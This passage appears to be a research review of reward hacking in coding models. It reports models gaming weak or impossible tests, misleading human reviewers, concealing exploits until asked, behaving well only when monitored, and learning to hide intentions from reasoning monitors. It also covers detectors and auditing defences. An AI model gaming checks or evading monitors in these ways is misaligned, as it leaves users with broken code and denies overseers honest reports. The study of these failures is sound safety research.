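Zhang's experiment is the most direct evidence about natural false passes, but it used short exercises and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which trained on each task only a few times. The longer runs used the same 250 tasks, so they don't show what would happen with other tasks.

Rad and colleagues' theoretical model gives a reason to expect more harm from longer training. In it, when several correct solutions earn the same reward, training gradually concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. They derived this for correct solutions, but a weak test suite gives the same reward to incorrect programs that pass. If 30% of a model's programs for a task contain a mistake that the tests miss and 20% are correct, the same reasoning implies that training would eventually concentrate on the mistake. Zhang's main runs trained on each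 task only about three times, so they could hardly have shown this.

Training on a weak test suite could harm a larger model either more or less than a smaller one. A stronger model writes more correct programs, so fewer of its groups would contain only false passes. But it might also be better at finding behaviour that earns a reward on many tasks. Egashira and colleagues saw the same stalling and collapse in a 32-billion-parameter model, so size alone doesn't protect against planted faults. An instruction-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters avoided the "python" fault only because it never used the word during training.

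Harder tasks may also change the result, as the HardTests training runs on contest problems tentatively suggest. In larger projects, a model may be able to alter the tests or the code that runs them, which would give it one way to pass the tests on many tasks.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. The survey found no studies of how checker errors affect the training of coding agents that work on long tasks.

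## When the model learns to exploit the checker

The false passes in Zhang's training runs were mostly mistakes the models already made before training. A model can also learn to satisfy the check instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

When a wrong program passes its tests, the code alone rarely shows whether the model exploited the checker or made a mistake the tests missed. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, therefore look at how an agent worked as well as what it submitted. They count a pass as a violation only if there is evidence that the agent deliberately used a specific way around the evaluation and that this affected its grade. Without that evidence, they treat a wrong program that passes as a sign of weak tests. Other researchers compare a model before and after training, or set tasks that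 no honest program can pass.

### Programs that win over reviewers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of training a model for human approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually relies on a reward model that imitates people's judgements. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train one, so they used a simpler substitute. Reviewers in a pilot study had judged programs mainly by writing two or three simple tests, so the substitute gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between reviewers.

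A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs before and after being trained on problems from APPS. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs without knowing which were written before the training and which after. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. A program counted as correct if it passed all the APPS tests for its problem, 34 on average.

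Reviewers approved the model's programs at a rate 14.3 percentage points higher after it was trained, but the share of correct programs barely changed. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, reviewers accepted 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after it. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase.

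Before training, the model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, its wrong programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied more on testing, but some of these programs passed every test the reviewer tried.

This could happen without anything like an intention to deceive. Training a model to pass easy tests removes the bugs those tests catch, which are also the bugs reviewers notice. The loss of readability is harder to explain this way, because the reward didn't depend on readability. In a further run that rewarded only programs that passed all the tests, the model became more accurate and its wrong programs misled reviewers far less often. This suggests that the weak reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

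Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe on the model's hidden states, but it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had been almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A detector's success on flaws that were trained in deliberately may therefore be weak evidence that it can catch flaws that arise in ordinary training.

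### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured exploitation more directly by making the tests contradict the task. Suppose a test for the lantern task gives 9 as the answer for lanterns at 8 and 9, when the right answer is 8. A program can pass this test only by departing from the task description.

ImpossibleBench altered 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks to create two versions of each. The "one-off" version changes one expected output, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. In the main experiments, models were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

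GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The instructions and the available choices made a large difference:

| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting LiveCodeBench, loose instructions | 92% | over 85% |
| Conflicting LiveCodeBench, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Conflicting SWE-bench, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
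| The same, with an option to hand the task to a person | 9% | 12% |

The option to hand over the task, a form of abstention, helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than it helped the OpenAI models. Hiding the tests reduced exploitation almost to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on the original tasks and stopped models from altering the tests, but models could still exploit them in other ways.

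AI monitors that read records of the models' work caught 86% to 89% of exploits on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. For some of the exploits the monitors missed, the model had given a plausible technical justification, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

A pass is strong evidence of exploitation only when the instructions are clear. The loosest instructions were to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so the 92% partly reflects which instruction GPT-5 followed. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also object in *CheatBench* that inconsistent tests can lead models to make repairs that the models openly disclose. A developer who reads such a disclosure can reject the program, so the failure isn't silent.

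### Newer models

In the newest results on these tasks, pass rates vary widely between models. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude models on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All the passes were on one-off tasks. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones because the set-ups differed.

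Sonnet passed 22 of 60 one-off tasks with its usual instructions. It passed 8 when an added sentence said that an AI reviewer would check its work for cheating, and only 1 when the added sentence instead told it not to tailor its code to the tests. Its success on the original, solvable tasks didn't change.

In 16 of the 55 cases of exploitation in Ghosh's study, the model had fitted its program to the faulty test before running any tests, so exploitation wasn't a last resort after repeated failures. The number of earlier failed test runs also didn't distinguish exploitation from honest attempts. Failure may still add to the problem, since Zhong and colleagues had found that letting models resubmit after failing raised the average exploitation rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

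When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models admitted what they had done in all 55 cases. But in the 52 cases involving Sonnet and Opus, neither model had mentioned it before being asked. In tests by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, models didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

Phan and colleagues tested nine agents on tasks that appear solvable but offer a chance to cheat. Averaged over ten kinds of task, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. On software engineering alone, they ranged from 0% to 68%, with both GPT-6 models at 0%. But an agent that rarely cheats on one kind of task may cheat often on another. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, cheated on 95% of the mathematical research tasks.

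Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examined passing attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows the share of passed tasks with at least one confirmed violation.

| Developer | Earlier model | Highest rate | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The models didn't all run under the same conditions, so the rates can't show exactly how much their behaviour changed. A model that stops exploiting a task may also fail it, which removes the task from the calculation. But Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so the removal of failed tasks explains little of the fall in the violation rate.

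Many of these violations involved access to an existing solution. The rates measure how often a pass was poor evidence of the model's ability, not how often the code was wrong, since a copied solution can be correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can handle ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

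### From coding exploits to wider misconduct

A model that learns to exploit coding tests might also start to misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models information about possible exploits, either in the prompt or through training documents, and then trained them in the company's own coding environments. The models that learned the exploits also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Some appeared to follow the rules when monitored but pursued other goals when they weren't.

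Three remedies worked: preventing the exploits, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The third, called "inoculation prompting", is meant to keep the model from learning to associate the exploit with breaking rules.

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly without Anthropic's models and training environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced it at the UK AISI with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They used contest problems with deliberately exploitable checks. In one setting, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. In the other, the model first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the exploits.

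All four models learned to exploit the checks in the first setting, and the two Olmo models also did so in the second. Misconduct beyond exploiting the checks was much less consistent. Averaged over several tests, its rate was 4% to 6% in the most affected runs of the first setting and 6% to 13% for the Olmo models in the second. Most of the increase came from one or two tests. In the most extreme case, a model misbehaved 65% of the time on a test called "frame colleague" but no more than 6% of the time on the other tests listed.

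Some of the misconduct may not have come from exploitation. Training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised the misconduct scores of two models, an effect Anthropic hadn't seen. The smallest model also drifted slightly towards misconduct in a comparison run with the exploits disabled.

The replication doesn't settle whether inoculation prompting works. The highest misconduct rates on two tests came from runs that used it, but Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to draw conclusions.

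In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that models could pick up an exploit when only 1% of their training examples contained it, and that reinforcement learning then made the exploit more common and extended it to other kinds of task. The faults that Egashira and colleagues planted likewise depended on how often the rewarded behaviour appeared before training.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

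One defence is to look for outputs that the reward overrates before training the final model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, do this for reward models. Their method has four steps:

1. **Search for exploits:** A language model called the Hacker trains to get high scores from a fixed reward model. It also earns more when the Auditor judges its answers to be genuine, and loses reward for drifting too far from its original behaviour.
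2. **Select examples:** The system looks for Hacker answers that score higher than the answer people preferred, but for different reasons.
3. **Train the Auditor:** The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's hidden states. It learns to separate the selected Hacker answers from good human-preferred ones, and gives each answer a probability *A* of being genuine. The Hacker and Auditor keep training against each other, and the system stores exploits that the Auditor missed so that it can practise on them again.
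4. **Scale the reward:** The researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new model, using *A* to reduce the reward for suspicious answers.

The second step multiplies two quantities:

suspicion = (1 − *C*) × *G*

*G* is how far the answer's score exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. *C* measures how closely the answer's hidden state points in the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, *G* is 2. The suspicion is then zero if the directions match exactly (*C* = 1) and 1.5 if *C* is 0.25.

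In the fourth step, the new model's reward is

reward model's score × *A*^γ

A larger γ reduces the reward more, and the researchers used γ = 3 for code. If the reward model scores two answers at 10 each, the one with *A* = 0.9 keeps a reward of 7.3 and the one with *A* = 0.2 keeps 0.08.

The coding experiments used tasks with visible tests, and GPT-4 judged whether each program was an attempt to game them. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

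| Training | Programs that gamed the tests | Programs that passed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor therefore did more to help than supply the reward model with better training examples. The two 7-billion-parameter models improved by similar amounts. Even so, the Llama model gamed the tests almost five times as often after reinforcement learning as before.

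Beigi and colleagues also claim that an Auditor trained on one kind of exploitation can detect others. This held between sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistake, and needlessly long answers, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code was much weaker, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62, compared with 0.84 for an Auditor trained and tested on code.

An Auditor trained on sycophancy still lowered code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, which seems like a large drop for a detector with an AUC of 0.58. The starting figures in this test match those for Llama-2-7B. On that model, an ordinary penalty for drifting from the original behaviour lowered gaming about as much, from 60.8% to 47.9%. The sycophancy Auditor may have helped mainly by weakening the reward overall, rather than by recognising code exploits.

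The method doesn't apply directly to rewards from a test suite, because a suite has no hidden states to read. The researchers also acknowledge that it may miss failures caused by faulty preference data. If reviewers are fooled, as they were in Wen and colleagues' study, some preferred answers will be wrong. The researchers reduce this risk by checking the preferred answers against an independent measure of correctness, but that requires a better oracle.

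### Does training against a detector teach concealment?

A common objection to using a detector in training is that the model may learn to avoid detection instead of giving up the exploit. Suppose a model can solve a task honestly 30% of the time, and an exploit earns a reward of 1 unless the detector catches it. If the detector catches 90% of obvious exploits and 20% of disguised ones, the average rewards are:

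| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 |
| Obvious exploit | 0.1 |
| Disguised exploit | 0.8 |

Training would replace obvious exploits with disguised ones, so reports would fall even though the exploits continued. Ghosh cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues that found something similar. A monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of exploits, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions and outputs. But too much training against the monitor taught the model to hide its intentions while it continued to use exploits.

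Beigi and colleagues reply that their Auditor has already trained against a Hacker that was trying to evade it, so ordinary training should be a milder challenge. Their results give this some support. They measured the improvement with GPT-4 and the held-out tests rather than the Auditor, so the model hadn't simply learned to satisfy the Auditor. But the new model still earns more when *A* is higher, so training could reinforce evasions that the Hacker missed. Freezing the Auditor also carries the risk seen in RLAC, where a fixed critic became less effective as the solver changed. Continuing to train an auditor is risky too, as Agarwal and colleagues' experiment showed when one auditor almost stopped reporting.

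It may be safer to keep a detector's verdicts out of the reward, so that training doesn't directly favour evasion. Developers can then use the detector to find and repair weaknesses in the tests. Luo and colleagues did this in three case studies. Blocking the route an agent had used wasn't always enough, because the agent could reach the protected information another way, so they ran new attempts after each repair. After the final repairs, no attempt reached the protected information, and every pass was legitimate.

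Clear instructions also reduce exploitation without rewarding evasion, but warning a model that it is monitored might only move the exploitation somewhere unmonitored. Ghosh tested this by offering Sonnet a command tool falsely described as unrecorded. None of the four remaining exploits used the tool, but four cases are too few to rule out such a shift.

Keeping the detector out of training doesn't guarantee that exploits will be visible either. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, a model's written reasoning described an honest attempt, but its program exploited the check. This happened more often with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, though the researchers compared only a few runs. The Decoder reports that in the UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cheating cases.

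### Does training favour code that hides errors?

*AIRA* proposes that human feedback may also explain why some AI-written programs suppress errors and keep running. Reviewers notice a crash at once but may miss a wrong or incomplete result. If they rate crashing programs lower, training would favour programs that keep running after an error. The paper calls this the "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis".

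Its main evidence is a comparison of 955 files attributed to AI with 955 written by people. An automatic scanner found 0.435 serious warnings per AI file and 0.242 per human file, a ratio of 1.8. AI files had more warnings in all three programming languages tested. In an earlier comparison of 300 files of each kind, the ratio for serious warnings was 1.32.

These comparisons suggest that AI-written code contains more of these patterns, but they can't show that human feedback causes them. Models might have learned the same habits from code in their training data before any human feedback, or developers might use AI for different kinds of work. The scanner also looks for patterns that the hypothesis predicts, and the paper acknowledges that some of them are deliberate and harmless.

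A direct test would train two copies of a model with rewards that differ only in how heavily they penalise a crash compared with a wrong result. Wen and colleagues' experiment comes closer than the file comparison because it examined programs from before and after training. After training, the model made fewer of the crash-prone mistakes that reviewers look for, while its overall accuracy barely changed. But the reward penalised crashes and wrong results equally, so the experiment doesn't test the proposed cause.
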